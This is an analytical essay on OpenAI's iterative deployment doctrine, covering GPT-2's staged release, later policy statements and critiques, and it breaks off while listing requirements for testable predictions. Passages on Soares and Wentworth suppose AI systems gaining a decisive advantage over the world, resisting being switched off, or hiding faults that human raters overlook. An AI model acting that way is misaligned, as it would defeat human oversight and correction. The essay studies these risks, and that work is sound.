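# OpenAI's iterative deployment doctrine and the predictions it commits to

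## What iterative deployment is and where OpenAI set it out

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, holds that the safest way to reach very advanced AI is to release increasingly strong systems, watch how each one fails in use, and apply the corrections to the next. On this view, a developer that built in private and released late would face its hardest problems all at once and without practice, and the public would have had no time to adjust.

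*Iterative deployment* is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems, learning from their use, and applying the lessons to the current system and the next one. *The doctrine* is OpenAI's claim that this practice is the safest way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the company means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Many firms release products often to earn revenue and get customer feedback, which requires no theory of safety.

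*Staged release* is a narrower term for widening access to one system in steps, by model size, user group or feature. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, attributes the value of staging to the time between steps, which the developer uses to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Staging works only while the developer controls the later steps. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights leaked 12 days later. A company can practice staged release without iterative deployment if it stages one system and never builds another. It can also do the reverse by releasing a long series of systems, each to everyone on the first day.

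*External deployment* means making a model available to people or organisations outside the developer. *Internal deployment* means the developer's own staff using a model for real work, before outside release or without it. OpenAI made a similar distinction between "internal development and external deployment" in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which is about its model GPT-6 Astra. Most of what the company has written about iterative deployment concerns external deployment, in which people outside the company find the failures.

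### GPT-2 in four stages, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or so of coherent prose, but withheld the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news articles, online impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version for researchers, called its decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

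Three months later, in a May 2019 update, OpenAI announced a plan for "staged release", which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release before the next. OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security research. The four stages were as follows.

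| Month in 2019 | Parameters (weights) | What OpenAI provided with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Sampling code and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a baseline for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, weights and a trained detector of GPT-2 text |

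(OpenAI's posts of February and May gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. From August it used the figures in the table.)

Research done between releases informed OpenAI's decisions about the next one. In August OpenAI reported a study by partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The company said that such results made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plan to release the largest one. By November the Cornell researchers had measured credibility at 6.07 out of ten for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. In this small case the company followed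 the logic of iterative deployment, estimating the risk of the next step from what it had measured at the previous ones.

The Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI released the largest model even though its detector caught about 95% of that model's text. In August, the company had estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

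OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of all threats and that motivated actors could replicate a language model without any release. OpenAI's failure to see misuse is only modest evidence that there was little of it, because nobody monitors what people do with a model they have downloaded. Others were also replicating GPT-2 during the staged release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. Other developers had released larger language models before the last stage, but OpenAI kept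 to its schedule to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, described the staged release of GPT-2 as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. It also proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because testers picked by the developer, as OpenAI's partners were, may fear losing their place if they publish unflattering results.

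### From downloads to an API, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI changed its release method with its next model family. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of an API, which let outside programmers send text to a model that stayed on the company's servers. OpenAI (2020) explained that the downstream uses of its models were hard to predict, so it "feels inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time". The API let the company extend access customer by customer and later narrow or end it, whereas GPT-2 had been released in stages by model size, and no stage could be reversed. OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live and cut off uses such as harassment, spam and fake grassroots campaigns.

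With downloadable models, OpenAI could use what it learned from one release to handle the next, but it could not repair the one already out, whereas an API lets it do both. Safety was only one of OpenAI's three stated reasons for choosing an API. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and another was that the models were too large for most users to run themselves.

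After nearly two years of this, OpenAI published a retrospective, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at the company. It described an approach that "emphasizes continuous iteration": analysing risks beforehand, starting with a small user base, studying pilots of new uses, monitoring, and reviewing incidents. Its main finding was that misuse had often taken different forms from those the company most feared. OpenAI had focused its early defences on political disinformation and malware, but it then found and stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company concluded that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone.

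That conclusion comes close to stating the doctrine, but OpenAI added in a footnote that it was sharing lessons from its own approach, not suggesting that every developer should adopt it or that it would suit every possible AI system. OpenAI also admitted in the retrospective that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse where it had no clear policy, an admission that later statements tend to leave out.

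### The phrase and the claim, 2022 to 2023

The phrase "iterative deployment" first appears among these documents in the November 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, where it has its own heading. OpenAI (2022) called the chatbot "the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". The company wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model for writing code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and that lessons from ChatGPT would shape those of more capable systems. Iterative deployment here differed from staged release. GPT-3 had begun as a private beta, but OpenAI offered ChatGPT free as a "research preview" and invited readers to try it immediately. It asked users to report harmful outputs and ran a contest for API credits to encourage them.

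*Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, is the fullest early statement of the doctrine, though it does not contain the words "iterative deployment". In it, OpenAI described deploying successively more powerful systems and gaining experience with them in the real world, which it believed to be "the best way to carefully steward AGI into existence". It also wrote of "continuous deployment" and a tight feedback loop. The claim was broader than in 2022, when the company had described a good way to run a language-model business responsibly. OpenAI was now describing a route to AGI, and it gave society's need for time to adapt at least as much weight as its own need to learn.

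Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) restated the position for a public that was by then using ChatGPT. It argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a technology. The company said that it released new systems cautiously, with substantial safeguards, to a steadily broadening group of people. It also treated delay as an ordinary part of the method, noting that it had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and public release and that later systems might need longer. In December, Mądry (2023) credited "the concept of iterative deployment" with much of the company's understanding in a statement to the US Senate, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*.

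### What changed in 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, turned the practice of iterative deployment into a named principle and gave its history. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress comes in a jump, a developer can only rehearse, by treating today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The company gave GPT-2 as its example. If progress is continuous, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and then "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

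OpenAI's 2025 text gives caution a different role than its 2023 text did. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI, that its decisions would need more caution than many users would like, and that it would operate "as if these risks are existential". It considered deployment the best available way to handle risks of that size, and expected that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important. In 2025, it presented deployment as a contribution to safety in its own right. It applied the word "caution" to its treatment of a whole model only when describing the outlook it says it has left behind, and it included no counterpart to the passage about slowing down.

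In the later text, OpenAI still listed an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible failures, warned that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and said that more powerful systems need additional safety measures. It also tied its claim that deployment aids safety to the "continuous world view", so the claim does not cover every way AI might develop. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from products in use also suits the company's commercial strategy. That is true, and OpenAI had said as much about the API in 2020, but having a commercial motive does not make the safety claim right or wrong.

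OpenAI seems to have revised the passage on GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which OpenAI wrote of "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and said that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The company's page now reads "initially didn't release", which is more accurate because the full model was public within nine months.

### Brundage's objection

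Brundage, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement and had since left OpenAI, praised most of the 2025 text but attacked its account of OpenAI's history. He said the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Fortune). He denied that any of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He also worried that the new account seemed to set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are alarmists and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies holding back, which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

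The documents of 2019 mostly support his account. OpenAI's posts about GPT-2 do not mention AGI. They discuss spam, propaganda, detection, replication by others and publication norms. The May 2019 definition of staged release, which includes evaluation after every stage, could also describe iterative deployment today, and the four models did increase in capability.

His "100%" is still too high. In February 2019 OpenAI refused to publish the full model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not announce a sequence of releases. MIT Technology Review described the move to staged release in May as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI could not repair a GPT-2 model once people had downloaded it, so half of what iterative deployment now promises was missing. The company's 2025 account also has some truth in it, because OpenAI did treat the decision partly as a rehearsal,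 an experiment in publication norms that the field would "eventually" need. But it expected the danger it was rehearsing for to grow continuously over time rather than in a jump.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a related point to Nolan, that the company had not made the case that its new standards were better than the old ones. The article also noted that the term "staged deployment" was missing from the 2025 text. OpenAI still included the idea there, writing that it might limit a model to trusted users or constrained environments in future cases where the risks had become unacceptable. In 2022, starting with a small user base had been part of its normal procedure.

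### The doctrine in 2026

OpenAI still uses the phrase. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles for the company. Under the last, adaptability, OpenAI reserves the right to change course. According to The Decoder, Altman gave GPT-2 as an example, saying that the worries about releasing the weights had proved overblown in hindsight but that the episode had led to the strategy of iterative deployment. Altman thus agrees with Brundage that the strategy grew out of GPT-2, but still calls the worries overblown, which Brundage disputed. As in November 2019, the evidence that they were overblown is that no misuse was observed after a release OpenAI had deliberately slowed. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) said that trouble with a model in limited internal use had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment",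 which stretches the term to cover a system that outsiders had not yet received.

Whether the 2019 release of GPT-2 counts as iterative deployment affects how to read OpenAI's later releases. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was at first limiting its strongest model to businesses, so that they could address vulnerabilities before wider release. If GPT-2 was iterative deployment, the Astra restriction follows the doctrine, as does any delay that OpenAI uses to learn something. If GPT-2 was the opposite of iterative deployment, the restriction is a departure that needs special justification, and a release without stages is the normal case. The documents from 2020 to 2023 favour treating caution as part of the doctrine, but the GPT-2 record suggests that it should count only when the company plans to learn from the delay. OpenAI met that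 condition from May 2019, when it was studying each stage to decide on the next, but what it had announced that February was close to withholding the model with no such plan.

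## The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI has never presented the doctrine as a formal argument, but its statements from 2023 and 2025 together supply eight premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can foresee all of a system's failures in a laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that safe AGI meant going "beyond laboratory experiments" and testing systems in the real world.
2. Capability grows in small steps. The first AGI, OpenAI wrote in 2023, will be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".
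3. Mistakes are still affordable. OpenAI wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".
4. Use reveals failures. Iterative deployment, according to OpenAI in 2025, "helps us understand threats from real world use".
5. The developer can correct the failures that use reveals. OpenAI relied in 2023 on "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".
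6. Lessons carry over to the next system. To make that one safe, OpenAI wrote in 2025, developers should "learn from the current system".
7. Society uses the interval to adapt. A gradual transition, in OpenAI's 2023 wording, gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand events, adjust the economy and regulate.
8. The developer will change course if the balance of benefit and harm shifts. In that case, OpenAI wrote, it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

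The conclusion is that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", and that deploying successively stronger systems is the best way to bring AGI about.

### What the conclusion needs

The premises support two lines of reasoning. The first is that the developer learns from deployment, because use reveals some failures that laboratory tests miss, and fixing them improves the next system. The second is that society adapts, because people encounter weaker systems before stronger ones. Both assume that each system is only a small step beyond the last and that mistakes are tolerable. The doctrine could still hold if one line of reasoning failed, but not if these shared assumptions did.

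If laboratory tests could find every failure (so premise 1 is false), release would teach the developer nothing about safety that it could not learn from those tests, and only the argument from societal adaptation would remain. Much the same follows if use does not reveal the failures that matter (so premise 4 is false), except that release may also mislead the developer, who could mistake a year without observed failures for evidence that the system is safe. The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 had this weakness as evidence of safety.

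If use reveals a failure that the developer cannot correct (premise 5), knowing about it still gives the developer some reason to hold back the next system. If corrections work but do not carry over to later systems (premise 6), each product becomes safer during its lifetime, but the approach to AGI does not. OpenAI's own caveat about such lessons matters little if a mistake with the next system would be minor, but it becomes very important if the mistake would be irreversible.

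Societal adaptation (premise 7) provides much of the reason for releasing a model to the general public, because people need access to a system to gain experience of it. Without this premise, a developer could still find many failures by giving the model to a small group of chosen customers, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-3. Learning would still favour wide release to some degree, because some kinds of misuse appear only when anyone can sign up.

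If capability jumps (premise 2), neither the developer's lessons nor the public's habits will fit the new system. OpenAI accepts this and limits its claim to a world where capability grows continuously. Whether the steps have been small is an empirical question.

OpenAI expects the premise about low stakes, unlike the others, to become false. It wrote in 2025 that "As AI becomes more powerful, the stakes grow higher". The argument will therefore stop holding at some unknown point, and the promise to change course (premise 8) exists to deal with that. The case for releasing today's model doesn't depend on the promise, but a policy that runs all the way to AGI needs it, because otherwise the company would keep releasing models after its reason for doing so had lapsed. One option OpenAI listed for that stage is to keep the AI to itself and release only tools or technologies that the AI had developed.

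### Gradual compared with what

The argument concludes that iterative deployment is better than the alternatives, so its strength depends on what they are. The main alternative in OpenAI's statements is a sudden transition after private development. In 2023, OpenAI also rejected stopping AI development forever as neither possible nor desirable.

Many policies lie between those two. A developer could release in steps with long waits between them. It could keep building but show new systems only to selected testers and governments, or it could stop at the present level and spend years studying the models it already has. Several developers could also agree on a common pace. OpenAI was open to a version of the last idea, writing that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. But it did not compare continuous deployment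 with any of these policies, so its argument that gradual is better than sudden does not establish that continuous deployment is the "best way" to reach AGI.

The conclusion also has a gap between its two halves, because a gradual transition happens to the whole world, while iterative deployment is one company's practice. To connect them, OpenAI has to assume that its releases make the transition more gradual and do not simply make everything happen sooner. A release can do both, since it shows the public what the technology can do but also attracts investors and rivals, who may then build the next system sooner.

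### Alexander's objection: release, then wait

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pressed this point within weeks in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He argued that a company that believed OpenAI's reasons would release one system, then wait to release the next until society had fully adapted to the first and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had learned everything they could from it.

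OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. He concluded that OpenAI supported gradualism only in the sense that it was not doing a lot of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

Speed matters to Alexander because faster AI progress leaves less time to solve alignment, which he calls "burning timeline". Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. If researchers must solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, their time has shrunk from twenty years to eight, and even harmless chatbots use up some of that time if they hasten the dangerous systems. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.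 The new forecast also doesn't show how much of the change OpenAI caused.

His objection does not depend on those dates. None of the eight premises specifies how long the developer should wait between releases, yet several describe things that take time: someone has to notice a failure, engineers have to fix it, and legislatures have to act. If society needs three years to absorb each system, absorbs them one at a time, and receives a new one every year, the backlog grows by two years with every release, however small each step in capability.

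Taken literally, Alexander's schedule would never allow a second system, because no society finishes adapting to an important technology. In a workable version, the developer would wait until it was learning little from further use of the current system and the most urgent public defences were in place. OpenAI came close to the first condition with GPT-2, when it studied each model before releasing a larger one, but it has not made any such test part of the doctrine.

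### The replies open to OpenAI

OpenAI gave one reply itself, in a footnote to the 2023 statement. AGI might arrive soon or late, and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors might be slow or fast. OpenAI wrote that "many of us" thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and, by leaving less "compute overhang", to make a slow takeoff more likely.

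A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers have not yet used for their largest AI systems. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If developers held back for a decade, unused capacity would pile up, and whoever resumed first could jump to a far larger system. The world would then get perhaps a decade of progress in a year or two. If developers have instead been using the largest available machines, the next large gain has to wait until someone pays for bigger ones.

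Alexander reconstructed a related argument about methods. It assumes that people can study and control an AI somewhat smarter than any person, which he labels IQ 200, but not one at IQ 1000. If researchers have already found the easy ways to get more from each chip, the IQ 200 system needs much more hardware to reach IQ 1000. Going from a $100 million computer to a $1 billion one is slow, and other people would notice. If researchers haven't found those easy improvements, the IQ 200 system might find them and improve itself quickly on the machines it has.

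Both versions support building quickly, but they give much less support for releasing, since a company could use up the overhang in private. The hardware version also assumes that AI development doesn't affect how fast the supply of chips grows. If income from AI products pays for new chip factories, rapid development adds to the stock it is supposed to use up. The reply also fits poorly with the premise about low stakes. Short timelines with a slow takeoff trade years before AGI, when mistakes do little harm, for years afterwards, when they do more. OpenAI had wanted people to settle what they want from AI in the years before AGI.

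Another reply is based on competition. In Alexander's reconstruction, careful developers have a lead of, say, two years over careless ones, and they can use it only once, by slowing down. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying offensive things, while slowing down just before dangerous systems appear would give them two more years with systems close to the dangerous ones. So careful developers should keep going at full speed and slow down later.

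This reasoning depends on a third reply, that stronger models are more useful to safety researchers than weaker ones. OpenAI made that claim directly: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." Alexander also gave a "fire alarm" argument, that an early, limited AI disaster would alarm governments into acting, and that moving fast now might leave more time between that disaster and something far worse. The race, compute and fire-alarm arguments were his guesses at what OpenAI believed, since he had not asked.

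He doubted that going faster now would give more time later. DeepMind had once thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within a few months of OpenAI's, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator DALL-E. In his view, the race had moved everyone forward together, so nobody had a lead left to use.

On the value of stronger models, the alignment researchers he had talked to said they already had as much work as they could handle, and would prefer to understand the current systems before the next ones came out. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. He also answered that the plan requires people to behave well later, under growing temptation not to. Companies would have to use their lead for safety work instead of products,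 and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis.

The informal testimony of a few researchers is thin evidence for the reply about stronger models, but a more serious problem is that the reply weakens the case for premise 6, that lessons carry over. Alexander's example is that alignment researchers in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful by studying industrial robot arms. The less a weak system teaches about a strong one, the more reason there is to hurry to the strong one, and the less reason to accept premise 6. If lessons do carry over well, time spent on today's models is nearly as valuable as time spent later, so there is little reason to hurry. OpenAI could consistently hold that lessons carry over well between neighbouring systems and less well between distant ones. The developer would then have to learn enough at each step to prepare for the next, which brings back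 Alexander's question of how long to stay at each one.

### Soares on problems that allow one attempt

Before OpenAI published the 2023 statement, its chief executive Sam Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard superhuman AI as extremely dangerous. Altman had written that developers must learn by deploying less powerful versions, because of situations in which there is "one shot to get it right". In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares (2023) replied that continuously deploying weak systems would not help avoid the one-shot problems he expected. In a blunter comment added later, he said that much more was needed and that no leading organisation was on track to acquire it.

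Trial and error works when people survive the error and can try again. Soares guessed that early AGIs would be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If so, the first serious failure of such a system could leave nobody in a position to apply the lesson. Weaker systems cannot fail in this way, so no amount of experience with them will include an example. Operators who observe a system that cannot resist being switched off learn little about how a system that can resist will behave.

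Soares also commented on the sentence that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, saying that he and some others expected sharp changes that had almost nothing to do with whether OpenAI deployed continuously. Altman left the sentence as it was.

In the published version, OpenAI claimed only to "minimize" one-shot scenarios, and deployment can plausibly do that. A company that has dealt with phishing and dubious medical advice for years will be familiar with those problems by the time a very powerful model arrives. Deployment does not address problems that first appear above some level of capability, and the number of these depends on how small each step in capability is. A developer that built in secret would meet the same problems with less practice, so Soares's objection does not support late release.

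Another alternative is for developers to stop increasing capability and study the systems they have. Soares said they could learn from these systems through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He thought that if capability progress halted, alignment research would still have many years of catching up to do. He agreed with OpenAI that safety and capability work often go together, but thought capability was far ahead. He also found the clause about changing plans too vague to understand. When a problem allows only one attempt, iterative deployment depends entirely on that clause, because the developer has to stop before the failure.

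### Wildavsky and the case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made the general argument decades earlier, mainly about nuclear power, chemicals and regulation. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) is a letter to *American Scientist* from April 1979, days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In it he defended his view that avoiding all risk is itself the greatest risk, and wrote that "Without error there is no learning". He argued that first models are rarely reliable and become safer as people use them and remove the faults. If society demanded a guarantee against error before every trial, it could try nothing new, and he doubted that the steam engine would have met that demand.

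Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that resilience, which he defined as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur, is usually a better strategy than anticipation, which prevents harms before they occur. In a passage that Short (1990) quotes in the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky writes that "one must sample the unknown in small doses" to keep society's ways of coping with surprise in working order. This is very close to OpenAI's position. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people could both predict a change well and know what to do about it. If nobody can foresee how AI systems will fail, as OpenAI holds, his rule favours trial and error.

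His conditions are stricter than OpenAI's, however. He recommended decentralised trial and error, in which many parties run separate risks so that some can fail while the whole survives. In the 1979 letter he wanted a variety of energy sources, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry. A dose can also be small both in the strength of what people try and in the number of people who try it. Small steps in capability limit only the strength. When a company gives everyone a new model on the same day, any fault in it reaches all its users at once.

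Wildavsky also allowed for catastrophe in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where he wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But he saw that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless. In the letter, he proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience, because leaving everything to resilience would overload it. Soares's one-attempt problems belong among the dangers to guard against in advance. The risk researcher Seth Baum applied the distinction to AI. His *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015) suggested that for some threats of this kind, reducing the probability of the event may work better than increasing resilience to it.

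Short found much of the argument for taking early risks hard to dispute, but had two criticisms that also apply to OpenAI. The first was that Wildavsky relied too heavily on experience. Poor prediction may result from a lack of theory, which calls for basic research more than further trials. The second was that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but gave little attention to whether they were fairly distributed. People harmed by someone else's experiment may not be consoled that society has learned from it. With AI, the developer learns most from the errors, while users and bystanders suffer many of the consequences.

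### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, drew a less comfortable conclusion from the same ignorance about the future. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology when it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted its effects on air quality. By 1980 those effects were plain, but the car was very hard to change.

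OpenAI's argument begins from the first half of this dilemma. Because prediction fails, the company releases early to learn what the effects are. Collingridge similarly advised making *corrigible* decisions, meaning ones that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes a decision as corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly. These conditions correspond closely to OpenAI's premises that use reveals failures, that the stakes are low and that the developer can correct what it finds.

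The second half of the dilemma is harder for OpenAI, because release helps to make a technology difficult to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces the loss of control to groups that develop an interest in keeping a technology going. Customers who build a business on a model and investors who pay for its successor are such groups. Wide use therefore produces knowledge about a technology but also makes that knowledge harder to act on. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's remedies included keeping several options open and managing this entrenchment, and that he favoured many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. The most advanced AI systems are very large and depend on that kind of infrastructure. An API does keep one important option open, since the company can still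 alter or withdraw the model.

Croy objected that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money. A developer has to pay for monitoring, bear the cost of errors and spend time on repairs, and it cannot decide how much to spend without estimating how bad the errors will be. If prediction were as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, nobody could make that estimate.

The same objection exposes a tension between OpenAI's first and third premises. A company that cannot foresee how its system will fail has to explain how it knows the failures will be tolerable, because calling the stakes "relatively low" is itself a prediction. The two premises are compatible if laboratory tests can put an upper limit on the damage a system could do, even though they cannot list the ways it will fail. For instance, a developer who doesn't know everything users will try might still show that a model cannot help build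 a biological weapon. The doctrine therefore depends as much on good testing before release as on experience afterwards, and the tests must remain reliable as the systems grow stronger.

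## How to draw testable predictions from a statement of policy

Few sentences in OpenAI's policy texts look like predictions, and OpenAI did not phrase its remark about low stakes as one. To find the predictions, a reader first has to sort the sentences by kind.

Some sentences express values. "We want AGI to empower humanity to maximally flourish in the universe," OpenAI wrote in 2023. People can reject this wish, but no observation could show it to be false. Other sentences are commitments, such as OpenAI's promise that it would change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps this promise, provided they can tell when the balance has shifted.

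Factual claims describe how the world works. For example, OpenAI's remark that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" would look wrong if the company's own tests had already found every failure that users later encountered. Forecasts also include a time frame. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we expect the transformative impact of AGI to start within a few years", which will look mistaken if little has changed by 2035.

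Some of the most important sentences combine a preference with a claim about cause and effect. "A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" is partly a preference and partly a claim that people who have more time will use it to reduce the harm. Someone who shares all of OpenAI's values can still reject the sentence because they doubt that claim.

### What a policy assumes about the world

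A policy makes sense only if certain things tend to happen, even though the policy itself, being a plan, is neither true nor false. A city that lowers its speed limit to save lives is counting on drivers to slow down and on slower cars to kill fewer people. If drivers ignore the signs, the city has lost its reason for the lower limit, though saving lives is still a good aim. Continuous deployment depends in the same way on the doctrine's premises, such as the premise that use reveals failures.

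Majone (1980), in *Policies as Theories*, compared testing a policy with testing a scientific theory. On the conventional view he described, an analyst needs three things to judge a policy by its results: a way to separate its effects from everything else going on, a well-tested theory of how the means lead to the end, and agreement on the goals. If any of these is missing, he wrote, no objective test is possible.

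The doctrine does badly on this standard. Nobody can easily trace a safer or more dangerous world to one company's releases, because other developers release models, governments pass laws and security teams improve their defences at the same time. No well-tested theory connects deploying chatbots with a safe AGI, since that connection is what the doctrine asserts. People agree more about goals, at least about avoiding catastrophe, though they differ over how much risk they would accept for the benefits. Waiting for AGI would not settle whether the doctrine was right, because a good outcome could be luck and a bad enough one might leave no survivors to check.

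Majone concluded that evaluators should study the process as well as the results. For the doctrine, that means checking the intermediate steps, such as how soon someone notices a failure and how long the fix takes. Researchers can observe these many times before anyone builds AGI.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, stated one of these steps as a prediction in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a response to a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Barak expected "more accidents and harmful outcomes" long before AI systems become able to kill everyone. An accident therefore doesn't count against his prediction, but a catastrophic failure with no milder ones before it would. Below the post, a commenter on Barak's side conceded that people might explain the early failures away, and would then have "had many shots and missed them all". So evidence that failures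 are discovered early doesn't show that anyone corrects them.

### The sceptical rival

It is fairer to compare the doctrine with the view that developers notice and fix mild failures but miss severe or hidden ones, or fix them too late. Hardly anyone believes that developers never fix anything, and that view would be easy to refute.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, tells a story of this kind on his blog, Cold Takes. In it, people test AI systems and respond to early problems, but this isn't enough because safety is hard to measure and there are strong incentives to keep scaling up and deploying.

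*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains how hidden failures could accumulate. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth argued that training a model on human ratings of its answers has a similar effect, since it removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. Other failures take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a test would have needed decades of large-scale use to reveal the harm.

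Supporters of the doctrine have a good answer to part of this, which is that severe failures usually attract attention. Wentworth himself allowed that "Dead bodies draw attention". If that is the main influence, people should detect severe failures sooner than mild ones, and companies should work harder to fix them. The sceptic expects detection and correction to take longer as failures become more serious. Observers can check which pattern holds, but only if they record how severe each failure was.

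Yudkowsky and Soares go further than this sceptic. In a passage quoted under Barak's post, they repeat Soares's point that some problems allow only one attempt, and add that an AI people can safely test does not see a realistic option of killing everyone. Barak called their outlook "anti empirical" because apparently no evidence from today's systems could change it. One commenter named results that would matter, such as models almost never failing safety tests on tasks within their abilities, or people fully understanding the smallest GPT-2 model, but added that such results would probably not change their overall view. The record of released models is therefore a better test of the milder sceptic's claim than of Yudkowsky and Soares's.

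### Five requirements for a checkable prediction

A testable prediction needs a quantity, a population of cases, a deadline, a threshold, and a rival view that implies a different result. One example of a policy statement to test is OpenAI's 2023 belief that the best way to handle the challenges of deployment "is with a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

1. *A quantity.* "Tight" and "rapid" suggest speed, but OpenAI did not say what to time. Two measures fit. *Detection time* runs from a failure's first occurrence to its recognition by someone able to act on it, and *correction time* runs from recognition to a fix that is in force for all affected users.
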